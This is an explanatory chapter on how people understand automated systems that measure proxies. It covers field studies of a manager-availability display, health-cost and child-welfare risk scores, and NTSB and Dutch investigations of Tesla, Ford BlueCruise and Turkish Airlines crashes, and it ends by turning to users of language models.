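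## Field studies of systems in use at work

Systems used at work often predict something other than what their users want to know, and those users have information the systems lack. Field studies have followed office workers who saw estimates of whether their manager was free and child protection workers who saw scores meant to show which children were in danger.

### A display outside the manager's door

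Tullio and colleagues put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. For six weeks, each screen displayed a colour between red and green to show whether visitors could interrupt the manager. The software estimated this from typing and mouse movements, the windows in use on the manager's computer, nearby wireless networks and sound in the office. To train it, the researchers had asked each manager once an hour for three months how interruptible they were. Its models matched those answers 94% to 98% of the time.

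The researchers interviewed eight of the managers' subordinates once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart. None of them knew anything about programming. Four saw only the colour, while the other four also saw up to three of the features that contributed most to the current estimate, such as "talking detected".

The subordinates already judged whether a manager was free by checking whether the door was open, listening for talking and sometimes looking at the manager's online calendar. Many assumed that the system used the calendar too, but it had no access to the manager's schedule or to the state of the door.

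Over the weeks, participants named fewer sensors, and a larger share of those they named were right because they dropped wrong ideas. The average number of correct sensors barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. Seeing the features made no significant difference. Participants did learn of new sensors from the screen, but they had nearly always stopped mentioning them by the next interview, except for sound. Tullio and colleagues suggest that technical inputs, such as a change of window, may be harder to remember than conversations and calendars. That would fit the later finding that people predict an algorithm better when the idea behind it comes easily to mind.

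Participants ruled out sensors for various reasons. One correctly decided that there were no cameras because they would be "too Big Brother". Another tried a sensible test by talking with her manager in the office. The display didn't change, so she wrongly concluded that the system didn't use sound. The system combined several inputs, so sound could count towards the estimate without changing the display's colour on that occasion. A drowsiness alarm that responds to a single measurement is easier to test.

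Beliefs about how the system worked were more stable than beliefs about its sensors. Two people described a series of yes-or-no rules, and two described a ranked list of recognisable activities. Three thought that the system compared the manager's current activity with an average, which was the closest to the truth, although two of them had never seen the features. The eighth was the participant who believed that the manager set the display by hand. This person saw the features but thought they were the manager's reasons for choosing the colour. The participant thus fitted an accurate explanation into a completely wrong model, much as Moray's theory of cognitive lockup would predict for an expert.

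### What the display could not sense

The system couldn't detect whether the manager was in the room. It produced an estimate from its sensors either way, so the screen could show the manager as available when the office was empty. Participants often complained about this in interviews.

The high accuracy figures did little to reveal the problem because they came from comparisons with the managers' own answers, and a manager who was out of the office presumably couldn't answer. Visitors also had a different view of when they could interrupt. In 15 follow-up emails about particular visits, people agreed with the display in only eight cases. In two of the other seven, the display showed the manager as free when the manager had left, and in the remaining five the visitor found the display too cautious.

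A list of the features behind an estimate couldn't have revealed this gap. "Keyboard activity" shows a visitor what the system has sensed, but nothing on the screen indicates that presence is missing from the list. Researchers have since run an experiment on telling users what information a model lacks.

With only four people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from showing the features. The groups also worked in different buildings under different managers, so any difference between them could have had other causes. Participants had little reason to study the display closely, since visitors said in only nine of the 43 short surveys they filled in at the doors that they had relied on it to decide whether to interrupt. The study does show that wrong beliefs can survive weeks of ordinary use, which an hour-long laboratory session can't establish.

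### Health costs in place of medical need

The door display had poor data on what it estimated. Other systems predict their recorded outcome well, but that outcome is a proxy.

The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such algorithm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). The programme was for patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost. Care for sick people generally costs more, so cost is a reasonable proxy for need unless some sick people receive less care than others. Care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill White patients, in part because Black patients had less access to it.

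At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the algorithm's scores against the outcome it predicted, cost, would have revealed little of the problem, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Doctors could use other information when they enrolled patients, but they corrected only a small part of the difference.

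The useful thing for those doctors to know was that the score predicted cost. Knowing its inputs would not have helped them much, since diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs are all sensible things to consider.

### Removal from home as a sign of harm

Child protection agencies want to know which children are in danger, but much abuse and neglect happens out of sight. Some agencies therefore use software that predicts whether they will remove a child from home and place them in foster care within two years. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a survey that found 11 US states using predictive tools in child welfare in 2021. Developers of a tool in Colorado chose to predict removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). But removal is the agency's own action,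 which complicates its use as a proxy for harm to a child.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, identify five sources of error that can arise when a model predicts a recorded outcome in place of its target. All of them can affect a prediction of removal:

| Source of error | How it arises | Example in child protection |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the target | Nobody discovers the harm, so the child stays at home |
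| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Support made a home safe and prevented a removal |
| Selective labels | The outcome is on record only after certain decisions | The agency never investigated, so there is no record of what it would have done |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on who the people were | Workers investigated some groups more readily, so those groups are over-represented in the records |
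| Confounding | Information missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A caller described an injury that led to an investigation and then to a removal |

Intervention effects are easy to overlook, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 children share a certain kind of family history. Each has a 40% chance of removal if the family gets no help and a 10% chance if it does. If workers helped 80 of these families in the past, the records will show

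80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.40 = 16 removals.

A model trained on these records estimates the risk at 16%, which is correct as long as workers keep helping the same share of families. But if a worker sees 16% and decides that the next such family can manage without help, the child's risk is 40%. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk had the same flaw.

Laboratory tasks avoid most of these problems. For example, guessing a meal's fat content doesn't change it, so the recorded answer can differ from the truth only because of measurement error. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on people making decisions with AI and found that only a small fraction had studied anything related to the gap between a target and its proxy.

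Guerdan and colleagues also describe the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that requires no knowledge of the software. The user imagines that the model predicts its recorded outcome perfectly, then asks what could still go wrong. For example, a model that predicted health costs perfectly would still rank a sick patient who gets little care below a healthier patient who gets more, and a perfect forecast of which children will be removed from their homes would miss every child whose abuse was never discovered.

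### What hotline workers knew

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child abuse hotline in 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener gathers information and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is high enough, the default is to investigate, and the supervisor must follow an extra procedure to override that default. Investigators never see the score, according to the county's human services department in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), so it can't directly influence a later decision to remove the child.

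For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors about five years after a county introduced its child welfare screening tool. Most of them knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. Their training had covered running the tool and viewing the score. The county had published documents about the model but deliberately told workers little, because the tool's designers feared that workers who understood the inputs would adjust them to get the score they wanted. One screener asked the interviewer which features the tool used, and another compared using it to having religious faith.

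The workers found ways to teach themselves. Screeners researched a family's history and then bet informally on what the score would be. Workers also ran the tool twice on almost the same report, for example with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person's records mattered. Kawakami and colleagues say that workers' guesses were often accurate, although they didn't measure this. Some of the workers' beliefs can be compared with the county's published description of the model:

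| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past reports raise the score | They did |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | They did |
| More people on a report raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Some records raised it and others lowered it, and welfare records had not counted since 2018 |
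| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The broad type of allegation had counted since 2018, but not the details |

The belief about the number of people may have predicted scores better than the table suggests. A report with more children often has more parents and victims too, so large families could still tend to get high scores. A worker can be wrong about one input and predict well because other inputs vary with it. Similarly, the people who thought a ranking was based on views predicted it well even though it was based on likes.

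Other results baffled workers. One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score, then re-ran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 even though the inputs appeared unchanged. These surprises led some workers to see the tool as unreliable.

### Using an input to find an error

The workers combined what they had learned about the tool's inputs with information the tool didn't have, which helped them judge when a score was misleading. For example, parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score even if the child is safe. A screener who knows this and has spoken to the parents has a good reason to discount a high score. In another case, workers attributed a high score to the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child.

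GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that workers' discretion reduced racial disparities compared with following the tool's scores automatically, whether or not they intended this. One worker, for instance, dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present.

Running the tool twice can't reveal a fault in the outcome it predicts, since the result is still a prediction about what the agency will do. Several workers nevertheless recognised that the tool predicted an outcome over two years, while they wanted to know whether a child was safe now. Some thought a two-year forecast was the wrong basis for their decision, and others found it a useful complement.

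Workers who saw a problem with a score didn't always act on it. At monthly meetings, an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the tool. Some workers said they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgment. They had a reasonable idea of where the tool failed but worried about disagreeing with it too often. In a laboratory, researchers might wrongly attribute the same behavior to misplaced trust in the system.

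The study covers 13 people in one office, and the researchers could not check which overrides were right. Finding out whether workers corrected errors in general would require knowing which scores were wrong.

### A fault in the scores

For a period after the launch in Allegheny County, a software fault made some of the tool's database queries wrongly return zero, so the model missed parts of a family's history. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The fault made it possible for De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to later recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones workers had seen.

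Workers coped well with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated about the same share of the reports that should have triggered the default to investigate, whatever score appeared. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underscored reports in the 11 to 15 range, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had picked out families with real problems.

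Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports for which the screen showed the default to investigate, and 57% of those for which it was shown in error. Outside the highest range of scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates.

The workers may not have noticed the errors. A worker who ignored the score and read the family's records would also investigate more of the reports that were scored too low, because the records still contained the missing history. The workers did take some account of the tool, since their decisions followed the model's assessments more closely after its launch. They investigated 58% of the reports that would have triggered the default before the launch, and 71% of those that triggered it afterwards. They probably used the score as one piece of evidence among several, which protected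 them from its errors whether or not they noticed any.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. The workers made up for missing data, but the study can't show whether they would also have made up for a correctly calculated score that was a poor guide to harm.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still consult the original records and that many had learned the job without a score. Newer staff might not do as well. Explaining each score might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to look at the records.

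### Team meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which covered 207 reports. The transcripts show what workers said as they decided, whereas interviews depend on memory and records of decisions don't show workers' reasoning. The county had recently introduced a tool that predicted a child's removal from home within two years, and it let only some teams, chosen at random, see the scores.

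These workers had received more instruction than those in Allegheny County. A mandatory three-hour training session told them that the score was based on past child welfare reports and public benefits records, and that it didn't use the current report. Even so, some workers didn't know which records the tool used, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. Teams also expected a high score when a parent had a criminal record, although this tool didn't use those records. They may have assumed that it did because they had just looked at the records themselves.

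The workers in Douglas County also guessed at scores. In one exchange, somebody guessed 8 and a colleague suggested 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the first worker decided to "stick with 8". When a score disagreed with a team's decision, workers usually explained the difference by a limitation of the tool, such as its reliance on old records or its lack of context. Many of these explanations were plausible, but nobody questioned the score when it agreed with the decision. The researchers found two decisions that changed because of a high score, but no significant overall relation between scores and decisions.

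Workers had particular trouble with scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The scale ranks children by risk, so a middle score does not mean a 50% risk. Even the top score of 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal, and scores below 9 meant a chance under 5%. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

The timing may also have limited the tool's influence, because teams looked at the score after they had discussed the report and reached a first view. In the apartment-price experiments, too, people who made their own estimate first had a figure they could stick to when they saw the model's. The transcripts come from the tool's early days in one county, and the workers knew researchers were recording them, so habits may have changed since.

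### A trial with 4,681 children

None of these studies can show whether a score makes children safer. Grimon and Mills tested this in an experiment in another Colorado county. Over 17 months, they randomly assigned households to two groups, and the teams of about five workers who discussed each report could look up scores for only one group. The tool predicted removal within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with child protection. Workers knew what it predicted and what went into it, but got no explanation of individual scores. They used the tool in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

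The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which came from outside the child protection agency. They combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index, including injuries, emergencies and visits related to drugs or alcohol. Children whose teams could see the score did slightly better:

| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0 (by definition) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
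| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | 60% lower | 0.004 |

The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The published figures are consistent with anything from a fall in injuries of about 43% to a rise of 2%. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and they hadn't planned the comparison of the worst 1%. Two findings support a real effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, and children whose team tried to see a score but couldn't because of a temporary fault did no better than those in the group without scores.

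With the tool, teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. The improvement did not come from following the scores, since teams investigated about the same share of reports with or without the tool and didn't become more likely to investigate children with high scores. Judging from the teams' notes, a quick summary of the family's past may have left workers freer to discuss what had changed recently.

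This makes sense if the risk of removal is a poor guide to the value of an investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. They were at high risk, but another visit might have added little. The team had to decide where an investigation would do the most good, and even a perfect measure of danger would only be a proxy for that.

Access to the score may also have reduced a racial disparity. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but with it they investigated both groups at comparable rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

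At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool summarised a family's history and didn't cover every aspect of future risk. Workers in Allegheny County had been told much less. The trial can't show whether knowing more about the tool contributed to the better results, because the same workers, with the same knowledge, handled both groups of households. It measured the effect of showing the score to workers who knew what it predicted. Measuring the effect of that knowledge would require a trial in which some workers see the score without being told what it predicts.

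## Crash investigations where a system measured the wrong thing

Researchers in child welfare could seldom tell which risk scores were wrong, but crash investigators start with a known failure and work back to what the system measured beforehand. Investigators of a Tesla crash in 2016, two Ford crashes in 2024 and an airliner crash in 2009 found that in each case automation had acted on a measurement that poorly reflected the real situation.

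The Tesla and the Fords had partial driving automation, also called Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and must take over when the car fails to respond to something. People are bad at this kind of watching, so manufacturers add a monitor that warns drivers who seem to have stopped paying attention. The monitor's target is attention, and each manufacturer chose its own proxy for it.

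### Steering-wheel torque in Williston

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida. The Tesla, travelling at 74 mph with its Autopilot system on, hit the trailer without braking and passed underneath, killing its driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that either driver could have seen the other vehicle in time to prevent the crash. The car data it examined showed no input from the Tesla's driver in the last 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

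As a proxy for attention, Autopilot measured torque, the turning force that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. The weight of resting hands was enough to register. If the car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel", then sounded a chime, then a louder one, and eventually slowed to a stop.

A driver can touch the wheel while looking elsewhere, or watch the road closely with both hands off it. The NTSB reasoned that driving is mainly a visual task, so a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. It called steering-wheel torque "a poor surrogate means" of judging engagement.

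On this trip, however, the proxy taken at face value indicated a driver who was hardly engaged, so it didn't keep giving false reassurance. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car registered torque for only 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%. The car displayed its first warning seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but the driver always restarted the sequence by touching the wheel before the second chime. Once, the car went nearly six minutes without registering his hands.

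Autopilot therefore had a weak measure of attention and a lenient rule for acting on it. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes without torque. At lower speeds there was usually no warning at all. Four months after the crash, Tesla shortened the wait at higher speeds and disabled automatic steering for up to an hour after three warnings, but Autopilot still used torque as its proxy for attention.

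The car warned the driver to hold the wheel, so he could have known what it was measuring. In the owner's manual, Tesla also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, with full attention. The car still let him use it on roads that vehicles could enter from the side. Tesla had not designed the system to detect vehicles crossing its path, and a driver who understood the torque monitor might still not know this.

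The NTSB concluded that the crash happened because the truck driver failed to give way and the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car's driver disengage for so long, and it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense a driver's engagement.

### Gaze in San Antonio

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, while a camera on the steering column tracks their head and eyes. Gaze should be a better proxy for attention than steering torque, since drivers have to see the road to respond to it. But in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

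The software sorted the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windshield, the instruments and the central screen, and counted the driver as attentive only when looking at the windshield. If the driver looked elsewhere for five seconds straight, the car gave an alert. A forward gaze of 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer.

On 24 February 2024, a driver in San Antonio was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. At 9:48 p.m., his car hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The car had recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

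| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 seconds |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked away from the road for four of the five seconds, but no single glance came close to the five-second limit. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each glance at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices. The danger came from repeated short glances, a pattern that a timer can't detect if it restarts each time the driver looks ahead.

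A 0.2-second glance is much shorter than the time people need to respond to a hazard. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond if they had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, and 2 seconds if they had looked away for more than 1.6. The San Antonio driver never looked at the road for longer than 0.4 seconds in that final stretch, although the Honda had been in clear line of sight for about 12 seconds.

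Ford had told drivers in the manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times. This driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He had also received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, so he had some chance to learn that looking up would end an alert. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and the car had also classified him as paying attention. He may have taken the lack of further alerts to mean that he was looking up often enough, but the evidence cannot confirm this.

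The NTSB concluded that Ford's monitor did not effectively reduce distraction, because brief glances reset the timer. It attributed the crash to distraction due to overreliance on BlueCruise and listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause.

### A phone in the line of sight

Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Mach-E travelling at 72 mph hit a parked car and pushed it into another. The system had recorded the driver's eyes on the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture the same camera took two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark object that looked like a phone.

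Investigators tested whether the monitor would class a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. They put a driver in a parked Mach-E, in the same position as the driver in the picture, and asked him to look at a phone and at several markers. The software classed his gaze as forward when he looked at markers on the windshield, and almost always as off the road when he looked just below the windshield. When he looked at a phone held in his line of sight to the road, it consistently classed his gaze as forward.

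The system used gaze direction as a proxy for watching the road, and the camera measured the driver's gaze direction about right. But it couldn't determine whether he was looking at the road or at something in front of it, and the phone was out of view from where the camera was mounted. More precise eye tracking would therefore not have corrected the mistake.

The test involved one parked car and one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that the monitor could have missed phone use, but not that she was looking at a phone. Investigators never gained access to the phone's contents.

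The crash also can't show how much the monitor's weakness mattered. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was also driving 27 mph over the 45 mph limit in a work zone. At the limit, she would have had a clear view of the stopped car for up to eight seconds instead of five, though at either speed another car may have blocked her view until it swerved out of the way.

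Even without a phone, a driver impaired by alcohol may look straight at a stopped car without paying attention to it, and fail to respond. Ford designed this monitor to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

The NTSB thinks the driver probably held the phone where she did to avoid alerts. If so, she had a correct functional model of the monitor and used it to evade detection. The designers of the Allegheny child welfare tool feared something similar when they kept its inputs from staff. Knowing a system's proxy can help people evade a system meant to restrain them.

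### Stationary vehicles at highway speed

In both crashes, the Mach-E also responded poorly to traffic. Its adaptive cruise control, which slows the car behind slower vehicles, did not respond in time to help, and neither did its collision warning or automatic emergency braking.

| System | Response to a stationary vehicle | What Ford told drivers in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | None above 65 mph, by design | It is not a system for avoiding crashes; nothing specific about stationary vehicles above 65 mph |
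| Collision warning and emergency braking | Possible, but Ford did not expect one at night at highway speed | They detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, but may work less well in conditions such as darkness |

Ford set the 65 mph limit because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped vehicle, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. As a similar safeguard, emergency braking required a confidence level of 5 out of 5 that the object ahead was a hazard. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera data registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The Ford requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

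Above 65 mph, cruise control will not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. This part of the error boundary is easy to state, but owners of the car would have had trouble discovering it themselves. Drivers rarely meet a stopped vehicle in a clear highway lane, and cruise control handles moving traffic well, so they would learn to trust it over thousands of ordinary miles. The NTSB called the manual's information about emergency braking "somewhat conflicting".

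Safety ratings wouldn't have revealed the limit either. The Mach-E did well in tests with a stopped vehicle, but those tests were at much lower speeds. The US government tested emergency braking at 25 mph, and the European tests went up to about 50 mph.

In Philadelphia, speeding also affected whether cruise control could respond to a stationary vehicle. Both Fords were travelling above 65 mph, but the work zone's limit was well within the speed range where cruise control could respond. Even at that limit, the system would have had to recognise the vehicle as a hazard, which was not certain in the dark.

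The NTSB doubts that telling drivers more would solve the problem. It says that expecting them to understand these limits while judging how fast to drive "is not an effective safety strategy". It prefers cars that restrict their own speed and keep emergency braking on. A US standard adopted in 2024 requires emergency braking to prevent collisions with stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, and to activate at up to 90 mph, including at night. Most new cars have until September 2029 to comply.

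### Rules for driver monitors

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates cars for safety, uses a more demanding measure of attention than Ford's. Manufacturers have to meet its requirements to get the top rating.

| | Ford's monitor in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
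| Forward gaze that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks away |
| Phone in the driver's hand | Not detected | Detected in specified positions |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a monitor that met the European requirement should have detected this. Another alert might not have changed his behaviour, though, since he had already received two.

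Counting glances over a longer period makes gaze a better proxy for attention, but a driver who is lost in thought with eyes on the road would still pass every gaze test in the table.

In its March 2026 report, the NTSB asked US regulators to require driver monitors that add up short glances and distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it. It asked Ford for something similar in new vehicles. The NTSB can only make recommendations. The United States then had no performance standard for driver monitors, although regulators had presented some early research in November 2025. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and scheduled the rule to cover all new vehicles from July 2026.

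### A radio altimeter near Amsterdam

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed about a mile from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people and injuring 120. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had shown −8 feet during the approach. The aircraft was at about 1,950 feet, according to Reuters' *Altimeter triggered Turkish crash, says Dutch safety board* (2009). The autothrottle, which controls the engines, reduced thrust in response to the false reading, as if the aircraft were about to land.

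The target was whether the aircraft had reached the last moments of its landing, and the proxy was a low reading from one altimeter. The proxy was wrong because the altimeter was faulty, and a working one would have given the autothrottle the right information. In the car crashes, the sensors worked, but the manufacturer had chosen to measure a quantity that could differ from attention.

*Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) explains that the fault also put two automatic systems in conflict. The autothrottle kept engine thrust low while the autopilot continued the approach. An aircraft with too little thrust can stay on its approach path only by raising its nose and losing speed. This one slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

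The crew had a better chance than the Ford drivers of noticing the wrong measurement, because an aircraft in flight can't be eight feet below the ground. But a pilot can recognise a false reading without knowing which systems are using it. To predict the loss of thrust, the crew needed a functional model that connected the left altimeter to the autothrottle. Without one, they could still have noticed the resulting loss of speed.

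Three qualified pilots were in the cockpit. The captain was instructing the first officer, who was gaining experience of the route, and a third pilot was observing. They reacted when an alarm warned that their speed was getting too low, but did not prevent the stall.

Albright writes in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that radio altimeters were the most frequently reported fault on the airline's 737-800s. Boeing knew before the crash that a faulty one could make the autothrottle cut thrust in flight. It reasoned that the cockpit had enough other warnings to alert the crew, so it relied on pilots to notice the consequences in time. Some pilots may even have learned from frequent faults without consequences that a wrong reading was harmless, though this is speculation.

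Dutch investigators blamed a faulty altimeter, an unstable approach, poor reactions from the pilots and insufficient directions from air traffic control, according to Aviation Week's *Dutch Safety Board cites 'convergence of circumstances' in 2009 THY 737 crash*. Albright objects that the investigators put too much blame on Boeing's design and treated the crew almost as bystanders. The disagreement is partly about how much a designer can expect from the people who supervise an automatic system. The altimeter fault explains why the thrust fell, but not why three pilots took so long to respond.

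### What the operators believed

Investigators had much weaker evidence about what each operator thought the system measured than about what it did measure. The Tesla driver and the three pilots died. The San Antonio driver spoke to the police and Ford but declined to speak to the NTSB. The NTSB was also unable to interview the Philadelphia driver.

The NTSB blamed overreliance in all three car crashes, but overreliance doesn't always come from a mistaken belief about the system. One driver might stop watching the road because they wrongly think the car will brake for everything, while another knows it might not and takes the risk. A better explanation of the system could help the first driver but would probably do little for the second.

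The two NTSB reports also differ on how much the Tesla driver understood. In 2017, the NTSB concluded that his use of Autopilot indicated "a lack of understanding of system limitations", but acknowledged that he may have known Tesla's guidance and ignored it. In 2026, the NTSB wrote that unfamiliarity with a system's capabilities had not been a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations. Both statements could be true, because a person can be familiar with a system and still misunderstand its limits. Neither statement is based on direct evidence of what the driver believed.

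The claim is even weaker for the Ford drivers. Investigators inferred the San Antonio driver's knowledge from his long experience with the car and his conversation with Ford. But Ford had not specifically told owners that cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and he might not have discovered this in 12,000 miles of driving. Investigators could not establish how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with BlueCruise.

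Gaps in the recordings add to the uncertainty. The Ford monitors stored only five seconds of detailed gaze data before each crash. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the car detected ahead saved nothing about the crash. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the saved data.

Investigators also can't tell how risky a behaviour is without uneventful trips for comparison. Suppose drivers made repeated short glances away from the road before eight out of ten crashes. If they did the same on eight out of ten uneventful trips, the glances would be little evidence of risk, but if they did so on only one in ten, the glances would be a serious warning sign.

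Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to regulators, three of them fatal. The NTSB thinks the national database is probably incomplete.

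### What other drivers believe and do

The NTSB cites a 2024 study in which Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% of owners were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, although none of the cars was. Owners who were more comfortable doing so also reported doing more things unrelated to driving, and owners of all three makes thought such activities were safer with the system on than when driving manually.

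These figures suggest that wrong beliefs about driver assistance are common and vary with the design of the car. But manufacturers attract different customers and advertise differently, so the design may not explain the whole gap. Comfort is also an imperfect measure of belief, because some owners may have known the system's limits and felt comfortable anyway. The figures also don't measure whether owners knew that their car was measuring torque or gaze.

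In a 2025 on-road study by Mueller and colleagues, which the NTSB also cites, people drove cars that required hands on the wheel. On average, they received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers warned that often presumably know that the car requires their hands on the wheel, so ignorance of the proxy is unlikely to explain why they keep letting go.

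A smoother system may make the problem worse. Reagan and colleagues found in 2025 that drivers spent considerably more time on activities unrelated to driving when they used a later system that could steer for longer without interruption than when they used an earlier one from the same manufacturer. Other researchers found that drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with a system that kept less precisely to the centre of the lane. Drivers can feel these small imperfections, which may remind them that they need to watch the car.

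Partial automation doesn't seem to have made up for this with fewer crashes. Cicchino found that Nissan and BMW models with partial automation had no lower crash rate than similar models with only crash-avoidance features. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

Attention may not be enough either. In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers saw a hazard ahead but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. They were paying attention, so even a perfect attention monitor would not have warned them.

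## Studies of people who use language models

The driver monitors in the Tesla and the two Fords each had one target, and an engineer could describe in a sentence what they measured. A language model has no single target. People type requests for poems, tax advice and computer code into the same box, and someone who has learned where the model fails at one of these may know nothing about where it fails at the others.

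### Why language models are a hard case

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) argues that researchers can't judge language models as they usually judge systems, by testing them on the task they were built for, because people use the models for more tasks than anyone can list. For example, a business owner who wants help answering clients' emails will find no standard test for that job, so the owner tries the model on a few emails and decides from the results whether to use it.

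Those few trials can mislead users because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. An update can also introduce errors in cases where the user has learned to trust the system, as happened to players of the assembly-line game.

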